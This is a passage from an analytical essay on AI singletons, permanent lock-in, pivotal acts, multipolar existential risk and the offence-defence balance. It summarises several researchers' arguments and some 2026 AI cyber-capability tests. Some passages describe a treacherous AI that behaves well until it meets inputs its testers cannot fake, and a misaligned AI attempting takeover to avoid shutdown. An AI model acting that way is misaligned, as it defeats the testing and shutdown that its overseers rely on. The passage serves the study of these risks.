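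A singleton could inspect both sides and punish cheating, so neither would gain by building the weapon or need to fear that the other had. It could also monitor laboratories and control dangerous materials. That might stop rogue actors before they acted, including those who can't be deterred, such as a sect whose members want to die. *Singleton*, a post on the risks and benefits of world government, expects that the danger of nuclear war would fade, that a single pandemic strategy would replace uncoordinated national priorities, and that workable rules for synthetic biology and AI would at least become conceivable.

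In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence might well have no rival, making it a singleton. It would plan better than people and develop technology faster, probably including weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power. The step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, leaving competitors no time to catch up. Bostrom also thought a superintelligence could help reduce or eliminate other existential risks, such as war or terrorism with advanced nanotechnology.

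Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to permit complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) is more specific, requiring the leader to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. This test is so demanding that a state a hundred times richer than its rivals would fail it if one of them could still destroy it with a hidden submarine.

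AI could also help people create a singleton. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection would make it easier to enforce a worldwide agreement, although better cryptography might make central control harder. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two routes to global government. One country or coalition might become stronger than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers might agree to stronger institutions because they feared a race. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars, so another catastrophe might prompt a more ambitious attempt.

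Bostrom thinks life originating on Earth will probably form a singleton eventually. Part of the evidence is the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. The trend has exceptions, such as the considerable growth in the number of independent states since 1945. A lead in AI is a stronger reason to expect a singleton, if one developer can keep it for long enough.

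The outcome would depend heavily on the machine's initial goals. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal would not deliberately abandon it, but a mistake in that goal could be just as hard to correct. Its makers might also give it the wrong goal on purpose, by building it to serve only themselves. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, thinks the greatest danger is that many people believe they already understand AI. Designers who believed this would be especially likely to give a powerful machine the wrong goal.

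### Ending the acute risk period

Some AI safety researchers set a smaller goal than permanent protection. The "acute risk period" is their term for the time when someone who learns how to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities could destroy the world soon afterward. A "pivotal act" is a single large action that would put humanity on a safer path, for example by preventing anyone else from building such AI.

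Under this plan, developers would first build an AI that people could trust with a few difficult but limited tasks, and use it to end the acute period. People would then have time to learn how to build an AI that could safely act on humanity's deepest values. Supporters think the first AI would be much easier to align than the second. In one version of the plan, the first AI would help scientists copy human minds into computers, and these fast-running copies would work on the remaining problems.

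Critics say a machine able to end the danger by force would be a superintelligent weapon that a small group would use to impose its will on everyone else. A supporter replied that copying human minds requires no attack on anyone. The copied minds or the final AI might still have to stop somebody from destroying the world. The supporter thought they could avoid having to do so if the developers had a large enough lead, finished quickly enough, and built a final AI that could persuade the world to step back. If any condition failed, the developers might need force after all, or a rival might finish a dangerous machine first.

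*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposes that many people and institutions share the work. Coordinating them would take more effort, but no single group would have to take such an extreme risk. In a 2024 strategy update, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also gave governments a larger role. It now seeks an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, and considers it more possible than before that humanity could take on a huge project to end the acute risk period.

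Ending the acute period would not by itself close the window of vulnerability. If a pivotal act prevented anyone from building a dangerous AI for fifty years, the danger could return afterward. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how the world could reach a state with no significant yearly risk of human extinction as an unanswered research question. It also raises the question of how little intervention in other countries would be enough to keep the world stable, and suggests that a successful national AI project could leave that question to a future superintelligence.

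### What can wait for a superintelligence?

One argument against working on our other problems now is that a misaligned superintelligence would take over anyway, and an aligned one would do the work better. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. They see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes human preferences, because both will probably arrive late in the period of rapid change.

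Other problems will arrive before a superintelligence can help with them. These may include highly destructive weapons, and AI that damages a society's ability to reason before the society learns to govern AI. People might also use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or an AI company. If they succeeded, they would later control the superintelligence, and nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power. The superintelligence might then close the window but protect the people who seized power instead of humanity.

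Some opportunities will also disappear. The United States and China could agree now that whichever of them builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it, but once one of them has won, it loses that reason to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect important agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last major space treaty has remained effectively unchanged for nearly sixty years, so rules written before superintelligence arrives could still apply afterwards.

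Treaties and institutions can take years to create, even with excellent advice, and elected leaders often hold office for several years. They may also distrust a machine's advice or follow only the parts they like. A superintelligence that knew how to prevent a pandemic could not do so if the responsible officials ignored its advice and it had no power to act alone.

Some problems can be postponed until a superintelligence can help solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement not to send settlers' probes beyond the solar system, at least for a time or without widespread approval, so that people can use superintelligence to decide how to share the stars. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that an AI race makes such delays difficult. Noticing and solving problems takes time, so a fast race would leave humanity prepared for only the easiest ones. The hope of leaving every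 problem to a superintelligence is therefore weakest in the years just before it arrives.

### The danger of permanent tyranny

An agency strong enough to stop every threat to humanity could also stop every attempt to remove it. Bostrom calls such an agency a singleton and compares creating one to putting all our eggs in one basket. When one state among many goes bad, other states may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and its reformers can follow the example of better societies. People living under a bad singleton would have none of these remedies.

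In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. His estimate dropped to 0.1 percent if the number of countries did not decrease and rose to 25 percent if only one country remained. Caplan offered these figures as rough guesses, to make disagreement clearer.

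Caplan noted in a post for Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Military defeat ended Hitler's in under thirteen years, while the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. To last, such a regime needs loyal successors, but competing with freer countries exposes them to ideas that weaken their loyalty. A world government would have no competitors. A superintelligence would not grow old, and a regime could keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies of one perfectly loyal system, a method that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. A world government with such AI would therefore have neither of the weaknesses that Caplan identified.

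Whether a singleton is worth this risk depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Suppose it removed every danger except tyranny, and that a tyranny of the kind Caplan describes would be permanent and as bad as extinction. Over a thousand years, a 25 percent risk of tyranny would equal a constant risk of about 2.8 percent a century in a divided world. If the risk in a divided world stayed at Ord's estimate for this century, one in six, the singleton would be much safer. But Caplan wrote on Econlib (2008) that nuclear war was the only other danger in the book that gave him pause. Someone who shares his view of those dangers should prefer many countries, and Caplan warned that uniting the world against threats might be worse than the threats.

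*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, argues that permanent tyranny would require several unlikely steps. A regime would have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking control of a great power or a world government, and then entrench its rule. This argument is weaker for a superintelligent singleton than for an ordinary dictator, because a singleton would by definition already dominate the world and would have unusually good tools for entrenching its rule.

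Bostrom's main reply is that a singleton could be democratic, contain many different societies and let them pursue their own goals, so it need not resemble a dictatorship or a huge bureaucracy. A superintelligence might enforce a few security rules and otherwise remain almost undetectable. One of Caplan's readers added that a would-be despot in a planned world democracy would have no foreign enemy to justify emergency powers, as despots usually do. Another reader answered that governments already ignore constitutional limits and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go.

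Shulman's treaty system might avoid giving anyone general power to rule, because it would need authority only over weapons of mass destruction and each state would help inspect it. But a system able to overpower any state that cheated could probably enforce other rules too. No state would be strong enough to restrain it, so the restraint would have to come from its own goals.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI systems could refuse to help with extreme attempts to gain power, even legal ones. This would make it harder for a person or faction to use a protective system to impose tyranny. But the system would have to distinguish a coup from a legitimate attempt to correct its mistakes, or it would block the correction too.

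## Could that protection last for millions of years?

A protective system would have to stay powerful and keep serving its purpose for as long as humanity needed protecting. No human institution has lasted even ten thousand years. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI would make it technically possible for an institution to last for millions of years.

"AGI and Lock-In" assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It need not be superintelligent. The paper claims that with AGI, people could build an institution that pursued any of a wide variety of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The goal might be to ban weapons of mass destruction, ensure that decisions are made democratically, or revere a particular religion. To succeed,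 the institution would have to store the goal without loss, find AI workers who would carry it out faithfully, and stop anyone from disrupting their work.

### Storing a goal without loss

Writing preserves people's values better than memory does, but it leaves many questions open. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology invented long after their deaths. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds instead. These could be digital copies of human brains, if those become possible, or AIs that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the institution's founders.

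A stored mind is a very long string of ones and zeros, and hardware occasionally flips one of them. The simplest protection is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and reset any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each copy of a digit has a chance $p$ of flipping between checks, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two have flipped, which has a probability of

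$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

If $p$ is 1 percent, the majority of three is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time. More copies reduce the error rate further.

| Number of copies | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million |

Real hardware is much more reliable than this. One figure for the failure rate of ordinary computer memory is about one in 67 billion per digit per day. At that rate, a single uncorrected digit would have a 0.4 percent chance of lasting a billion years. But if machines kept five copies of everything and corrected them daily, a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would have a 99.99 percent chance of lasting a billion years without an error, provided that somebody kept replacing worn-out hardware. Voting can also protect calculations. Several machines perform each step,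 and the most common answer becomes the input to the next.

Voting works only if the copies fail independently. If there is also a 0.1 percent chance between checks of an event that corrupts every copy in the same way, the error rate cannot fall below 0.1 percent, however many copies there are. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, so Finnveden and colleagues would spread copies across the Earth and eventually across space. They argue that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

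Distance does not protect against a flaw in the original. If the founders described their goal badly, every copy would contain the same mistake and error correction would preserve it. A hacker who found a weakness in the software might be able to exploit it everywhere at once. The authors are unsure about this danger, because a hack might cause worldwide damage in a highly centralised world but not in a more divided one.

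### Why a perfectly stored goal can still drift

An AI has to keep learning, which could cause value drift, an unintended change in its goals over time. If its goal sits in a separate file that learning never alters, protecting that file is enough to prevent drift. But human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking that new experiences can change. If AGI works like that, an AI's values could drift even if every digit of the original is preserved, just as judges can change what a constitution means while its text stays the same.

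An AI also has to interpret its goal. One that enforced a ban on weapons of mass destruction would eventually encounter an invention its founders never imagined, and would have to decide whether the ban covered it. AIs will also build successors, and solving the alignment problem for one generation does not solve it for the next. If the institution replaced its AIs every year, it would need a failure rate below about one in 9.5 million per replacement to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years without a failure. Failures that somebody noticed and reversed would not count.

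Nobody yet knows how to align even the first generation of these AIs. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the alignment problem. Human-level AI would be enough, and it could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban unaligned rivals. The AIs' values would also not have to match the founders' exactly. For example, an AI enforcing a weapons ban could misjudge a few borderline cases as long as it stopped every flagrant use.

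A protective superintelligence poses a harder problem than this one. Much of the proposed testing relies on testers at least as capable as the AI they test, and humans would be far less capable than a superintelligence. The paper suggests that many fast AIs might together check one slightly more capable than any of them. Otherwise, the institution might have to prohibit all AI better than its own. The most reliable protector might then be an organisation of human-level AIs that never allowed anyone to build a superintelligence.

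The authors propose several ways to prevent drift in the institution even if individual AIs sometimes change their goals. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI, which has had no chance to drift, and tell it only what it needed to know. AIs doing routine work could return frequently to a tested state. In both cases, the AIs would lack accumulated experience. After a million years of change, a fresh copy would have to learn a great deal before it could judge anything, and the briefing might change its values. The institution could brief several copies differently and have them discuss the answer. Some jobs would still require years of accumulated knowledge, so the AIs doing them would need supervisors. In research, supervisors would have to approve every insight, which would slow the work.

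Having many AIs with slightly different backgrounds vote on each decision could reduce drift further, because random changes in their values would cancel out, but it would require much more computing. A persuasive argument might also change every AI's values in the same direction, and they would then all vote for the wrong decision. Simulated crises could expose some of these weaknesses in advance. But a treacherous AI might behave well until it saw something its testers could not fake, such as the prime factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. To catch it, the testers would need to understand its internal workings. The authors think an institution willing to spend heavily on this would more likely than not be able to achieve it.

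As a last resort, the institution could keep its AIs away from anything that might change their values. It could forbid some philosophical inquiry, or halt technological and social change so that few new situations arose. But without that inquiry, people might never discover that the founders had been wrong. If technology stopped too early, nobody could leave the Earth before it became uninhabitable, probably in one or two billion years.

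An institution may have to ban philosophy to preserve some goals. If careful moral thought leads everyone to similar conclusions, an institution that allowed it would drift towards those conclusions whatever its original goal. The authors hope that few institutions would choose to ban such thought.

Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they say they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. They are less certain of this part of their argument than of the rest.

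### The assumption of dominance

The last part of the argument assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of reliably aligned AIs, and wants to keep its power. In the past, soldiers and police could end a regime by joining a rebellion or refusing to suppress one. A regime with loyal AIs in these jobs would not depend on human supporters, and nobody could harm it by refusing to work.

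In principle, the institution could replace the whole population with loyal AIs, though Finnveden and colleagues think stability would require nothing so drastic. A less extreme option is to have an AI watch each person all the time. In 2022 they estimated that renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But they expected computing to become much cheaper and the world much richer. They also thought much less surveillance might be enough, because the institution would mainly have to control highly destructive weapons, rival military powers and unauthorised journeys into space. People could still change many policies by voting, even if they could not overthrow the institution.

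An institution could survive without protecting humanity. The authors dismiss pandemics as a threat to an AI civilisation partly because AI does not run on biological hardware and would not need people. A plague could therefore kill everyone while the institution continued. To end humanity's exposure to existential catastrophe, the institution would have to keep people alive as well as itself.

The authors accept that some things could end even a dominant institution. It might meet a stronger alien civilisation, though probably not for billions of years. Usable resources will eventually run out because of the second law of thermodynamics. The whole universe could also be destroyed, for example by a "Big Rip", in which the expansion of space tears everything apart, but standard cosmology does not predict one. The authors are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because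 an institution could achieve that by stagnating completely. Aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 percent.

These estimates concern whether people could build such an institution if they tried, and give little indication of whether they will. The authors imagine a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to create it, but do not predict such an agreement. They do expect, as Shulman did in the earlier comment, that society will eventually settle into some stable state, though not necessarily a safe one.

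Dominance is also the part that most troubled Holden Karnofsky, whose essays argue that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky (2021) calls his earlier account of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks technology could remove many causes of change. People might stop ageing and no longer be replaced by new generations, governments might control events much more closely, and natural disasters might no longer disrupt society. Even the desire for improvement might fade once there was little left to improve. But technology would not obviously stop one society from attacking another.

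Karnofsky suggests that competition might end if the first developer of advanced AI gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead, or if the major powers agreed to divide the galaxy between them. If competition continued, the most ambitious and aggressive digital beings might populate most of the galaxy, which would make the future fairly predictable but not safe. Karnofsky also describes a world that deliberately preserves diversity and remains unpredictable. He does not know which of these outcomes is most likely, and thinks most of his case for the importance of this century would hold without lock-in.

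### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill is more willing to predict lasting effects. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, he writes that he thinks it reasonably likely that events within our lifetimes will shape the future for as long as civilisation lasts. He is answering the objection that almost everything people do now, apart from causing or preventing extinction, will "wash out" over long periods.

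Some of the mechanisms would give people more control over the future. An AGI could enforce a constitution and consult a fresh copy of itself when the text's meaning was in doubt, as if the US Supreme Court could ask Madison and Hamilton what they had meant. Rulers could live indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People could also choose the values of new beings, so that a dictator's subjects sincerely approved of the regime. They could even alter their own minds so that no evidence could change a belief they wanted to keep.

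Other mechanisms would remove sources of disruption. At technological maturity, no new invention could upset the existing order, and a global concentration of power would leave no outside competitors. If defence became much easier than attack, several powers could also keep their borders fixed, so MacAskill does not think lock-in always requires a single ruler.

Rulers would not need all of these tools at the start. A government might first make itself secure for ten years, then use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each stage lasts twice as long as the previous one and carries a 5 percent risk of losing power. The government would pass a million years in 17 stages and would have a 42 percent chance of getting through them all. If the risk were instead 5 percent every ten years, the government would have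 less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a thousand years.

Even on the doubling schedule, the protection would have a 25 percent chance of lasting a billion years and no chance of lasting forever, because the yearly risk falls too slowly. For permanence to be possible, the risk in each stage would have to shrink too. That risk might shrink as the government gained experience, but more and more of it would come from rare failures that nobody had yet seen.

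MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. Events before 2100 would then settle a substantial part of how good the future will be but leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is his personal judgement, and it covers good and bad outcomes alike, so it does not estimate the chance that humanity will become safe.

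### Hanson's doubts about stability

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality does not produce stable values. Cities, firms and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age as a body does, but it "consistently rots". He adds that immortality would not give anyone control of the world, since immortals could easily compete with one another. Hanson thinks MacAskill's argument depends on one AI overtaking everyone else very quickly, which he doubts will happen.

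In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson applies a similar argument to global institutions. Individual firms, empires and legal systems tend to decay, but open industries keep innovating because new competitors replace old ones. A world government would have no competitor to replace it when it decayed.

These comparisons apply less well to an institution designed from the start to resist change. Firms don't reset their employees to a tested state, and few programmers try to make software last for a million years. Software often fails because the systems around it change, and an institution could avoid that by freezing the world. But anyone who proposes this remedy accepts much of Hanson's point. To keep adapting, the institution would have to change itself without decaying, and no large organisation has done this over very long periods. Adaptation would be safer if an AI's values could be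 kept separate from the rest of its mind, but Hanson doubts that they can be.

He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would probably face alien competitors in about a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues accept that exception. It is a good reason not to say the protection would last forever, but it does not count against protection lasting millions of years.

### Stable protection and the need for correction

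The methods that would preserve a ban on dangerous weapons would preserve a cruel regime just as well. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, points out that each change of leader in North Korea altered the regime despite efforts to maintain continuity. A digital ruler would have no successors to change the regime. The group proposes adding random errors to AI systems, restarting them regularly or limiting their lifespans to give other people a chance to end a bad regime. These measures would also make good systems less reliable. They are intended for AIs of roughly human ability and would probably fail against one that could redesign itself.

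Even well-meaning founders could lock in a mistake. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill argues against permanently locking in today's best guesses about the ideal future, because they may contain errors that nobody can yet see. In *What We Owe the Future*, he recommends a "long reflection", a period in which people are safe from catastrophe and can debate what a good future would be before taking irreversible steps. He acknowledges the paradox that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

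Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to limit competition during such a period would be dangerous, because it might fix its own values permanently. He thinks many people want such regulation because they believe they already know the best values and fear those values would lose a fair competition. Finnveden and colleagues suggest building an institution that resists all changes except those made in a few ways that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This would help only if the institution could distinguish a genuine vote from one a faction had manipulated.

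Keeping a society open to correction therefore carries some risk. Suppose the founders of a permanent order have a 20 percent chance of locking in a disastrous mistake. Suppose also that if they let later generations revise the order, people would correct any such mistake in time, but each century there would be a one in 100,000 chance that someone used the revision procedure to destroy the protection. The revisable order would be safer for about 2.2 million years, after which its accumulated risk would exceed the permanent order's 20 percent.

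The founders might do better to make the order stricter gradually. Finnveden and colleagues describe a society that becomes more stable over hundreds of years as people grow more confident about what they want. If the risk from revision fell quickly enough, its total over all future centuries could remain small. But a mistake discovered late would then be very hard to correct.

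## What happens if there are many powerful agents?

A singleton protects humanity if that one agency works as intended. In a multipolar world, where several powerful agents exist and none can control the rest, every agent able to cause a catastrophe has to refrain from causing one, year after year. Even if each agent poses only a tiny risk in any given year, the combined risk can become large over time.

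Suppose 1,000 governments, companies and AI systems could each cause an existential catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. If these chances are independent, the yearly risk that at least one of them does so is

$$1-(1-0.000001)^{1000} \approx 0.001$$

or about 0.1 percent. Over a century the risk is 9.5 percent, and humanity has an even chance of lasting about 690 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, each actor's yearly risk would have to be about one in 1.4 billion.

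When the risks from individual actors are small, the total risk is roughly their sum, so a few dangerous actors can add more risk than many careful ones. If 1,000 careful actors each have a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, adding one reckless actor with a one-in-a-thousand chance would roughly double the total risk.

Real actors are not independent. If all 1,000 ran the same software and it could fail only in all of them at once, the yearly risk would be one in a million instead of one in a thousand. But rivals also react to each other. One country's preparations for defence may look to its neighbours like preparations for attack, and may make those neighbours more dangerous than they would be alone.

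### Deterrence, monitoring and mergers

Deterrence works on agents that want to survive and expect retaliation. If it prevented 90 percent of the danger, the rest would come from accidents and from agents with little to lose. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes one such agent, a misaligned AI that expects its operators to shut it down. This AI might sensibly attempt a takeover that would probably fail, because otherwise it faces certain defeat. It might also overestimate its chances of success.

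Monitoring could stop attackers who don't fear retaliation if the monitors can see into every laboratory and data centre that matters. Mergers reduce the number of actors. If 1,000 actors merged into ten, each as safe as one of the originals, the risk would fall to a hundredth of its original level. But if each merged actor were as dangerous as its hundred members combined, the risk would not change. A merger helps when its members stop threatening one another or when they all adopt the safeguards of the most careful member.

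| Arrangement | Risk per year | Risk per century | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 actors with no protection | 0.1 percent | 9.5 percent | practically none |
| Deterrence prevents 90 percent of the danger | 0.01 percent | 1 percent | practically none |
| Monitoring stops 99 percent of attempts | 0.001 percent | 0.1 percent | 1 in 22,000 |
| Mergers leave ten actors, each as safe as before | 0.001 percent | 0.1 percent | 1 in 22,000 |
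| All three together | 0.000001 percent | 0.0001 percent | 99 percent |

With all three measures, the risk is one in a million per century, the same as Shulman's estimate for a world policed by aligned AIs. A multipolar world could therefore, in principle, end humanity's exposure to existential catastrophe. But the last row assumes that monitoring works as well on attackers who cannot be deterred as on everyone else, and those attackers may be unusually good at hiding. If monitoring stopped only half of their attempts, humanity's chance of lasting a million years would be 61 percent.

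### Is it easier to attack or to defend?

How much protection is possible depends on the offence–defence balance, which compares the resources needed to attack with those needed to defend. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, because each state has more reason to fear its neighbours and to attack before they do.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with little military spending. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must spend heavily on deterrence and their wars are still large. A large advantage for attack makes war likely, but the wars are smaller, quicker and less destructive. This last result is not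 reassuring about existential risk, because a quick attack that took few resources would be the worst possible case if the weapon could kill everyone.

Advanced AI would probably make both attackers and defenders more capable. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model land invasion and cyberattack and find that when both sides increase their efforts together, the increase helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

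The cyberattack model is the simpler one. A system contains $N$ undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds $A$ of them and the defender finds and fixes $D$, each searching at random and independently. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the attacker can expect to have

$$A\left(1-\frac{D}{N}\right)$$

usable flaws. Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides are equally good at finding them.

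| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | about 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender each search a little for flaws, they mostly find different ones. As both search more, the defender finds nearly everything the attacker does. Similarly, a small army leaves weak points along a border where an invader can concentrate its forces, but a large enough army can guard the whole border.

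For an ordinary company, cutting usable flaws from 25 to one is excellent progress. But if one flaw were enough to cause an existential catastrophe, an equally skilled attacker could still expect to find the one that remains. Programmers also add new flaws all the time, which the model leaves out, so the defender has to find flaws faster than they appear.

Garfinkel and Dafoe identify conditions under which the defender eventually benefits. The two most important are that a fully defended point can resist attack and that the defender has the resources to defend every point. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors miss and too many of them would get in each other's way. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, and each has a 90 percent chance of stopping its target, then on average 10 missiles out of 100 get through, or 100 out of 1,000. More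 weapons on both sides therefore help the attacker. Drone swarms might be easier to stop with other drones, which can hover around a target and coordinate their movements, but Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is far from certain.

They leave pathogens to future research, but their conditions favour the barriers and sterilisation that Shulman recommends over vaccines. An attacker can choose from an enormous number of possible pathogens, but pathogens reach people by far fewer routes, so blocking every route is at least imaginable.

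Some people doubt that AI will change the balance between offense and defense much. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, bases this view partly on historical rates of death in conflict, which show no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* accepts that the lack of a trend is interesting but objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance.

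The objection is sound. Nuclear powers have almost no defence against a large missile attack, yet they have killed few of each other's citizens because they deter one another. The low death toll therefore reflects their restraint rather than their ability to defend themselves. The record of past wars also could not include one that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it.

### Two cyber results from 2026

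Recent tests of AI systems provide some evidence about the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The designers had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network.

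Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. But the testers had switched off the model's safeguards against cyberattack, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The test demonstrates a large advance in the ability to attack networks, but a company with alert defenders would be harder to break into.

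Defence advanced too. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that its Claude model had written mathematical proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Testing a program checks only the inputs that somebody tries, whereas a proof covers every input of the kind it describes. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, a proof that a program has no flaws of a certain type is complete coverage of part of the system, so an attacker gains nothing by searching that part harder.

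These proofs rule out memory errors only in code compiled for one type of processor, RISC-V, and only on inputs of up to 64 megabytes, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed. A few weeks earlier, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) had warned in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. It does not protect against dangers the specification omits. An attacker might still steal a password, exploit a badly configured server or trick an employee.

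We can't tell from these two results whether attackers or defenders are ahead, because nobody tested the attacking models against a network built from the verified software. The proofs are better evidence about the distant future, since they show how defenders might eventually verify a whole system. The break-ins are more relevant to the next few years, when most software will still be unverified.

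Neither result shows how hard it would be to defend against a biological or physical attack. A proof about software offers no protection against a missile, and an attacker can break into a simulated network without having to grow a virus. Defenders also cannot replace the human immune system the way a computer's owner can replace faulty code in minutes. The cyber results could matter indirectly if an attacker used a network to reach a laboratory or a weapon, but the attacker would still have to operate it.

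### Would biotechnology keep the danger alive?

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) argues that biotechnology could end civilisation whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, distinguishes an intelligence from the tools it uses to affect the world. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he could kill a million people in two years because he controlled the Soviet security services. Sotos concludes that people should worry more about dangerous tools than about the intelligence that might use them.

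His calculation is like the one for the 1,000 actors. If 3,000 molecular biologists know how to collapse civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, civilisation has an even chance of lasting 231 years. With 30,000 such biologists, that falls to 23 years. Adding a superintelligence no more dangerous than a biologist to the 3,000 takes only 28 days off the 231 years. Even a superintelligence with a 5 percent chance of ending civilisation each year would add the same risk as 50,000 more people like these biologists.

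Sotos expects "savant" software, programs that far outperform people in one or a few domains, to increase the number of capable people. Such software could help an unskilled person choose among the vast number of possible changes to a virus, which now requires rare expertise. Sotos expects software with dangerous biological skills to arrive before superintelligence, because a superintelligence would have to be good at everything else too.

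He also gives several reasons why biological defence lags behind attack. Microbes can spread widely before anyone develops a countermeasure. Repairing a living thing requires more knowledge than harming it, and medicines, unlike weapons, must be safe. An attacker can choose one method, while the defender has to prepare for all of them. Doctors are also looking for ways around the body's defences, for example to stop a patient's immune system from destroying a virus that carries gene therapy.

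These reasons are strong against vaccines and drugs, but weaker against barriers that are already in place when an attack begins.

The calculation is less convincing. Sotos suggests that about 180,000 people might have had sophisticated knowledge of genetic techniques, judging by scientific publications from 2008 to 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance a year of ending civilisation, it would have an even chance of lasting 3.8 years. At that rate, the chance of it surviving the roughly 11 years since 2015 was only about 14 percent. Either far fewer people have the necessary ability, or each is much less likely to use it.

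More importantly, Sotos counts the superintelligence only as one more possible attacker, but it could also protect people from the others. If it stopped 99 percent of attempts by the 3,000 biologists, civilisation would have an even chance of lasting about 23,000 years instead of 231. To raise that to a million years, the superintelligence would have to stop all but about one in 4,300 attempts. Sotos dismisses the idea of creating a benevolent superintelligence for protection as "the pinnacle of hubris". Hubris may be a good reason not to rely on such a protector, but it does not show that the protector would fail.

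Sotos's argument is therefore most useful for identifying a condition for ending humanity's exposure to existential catastrophe. A superintelligence must control access to dangerous biotechnology or protect people from its products, or the risk from everyone else remains. In a multipolar world, no superintelligence can impose such controls on all the others, and their owners may want to keep biological research secret.

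### Safe systems and unsafe interactions

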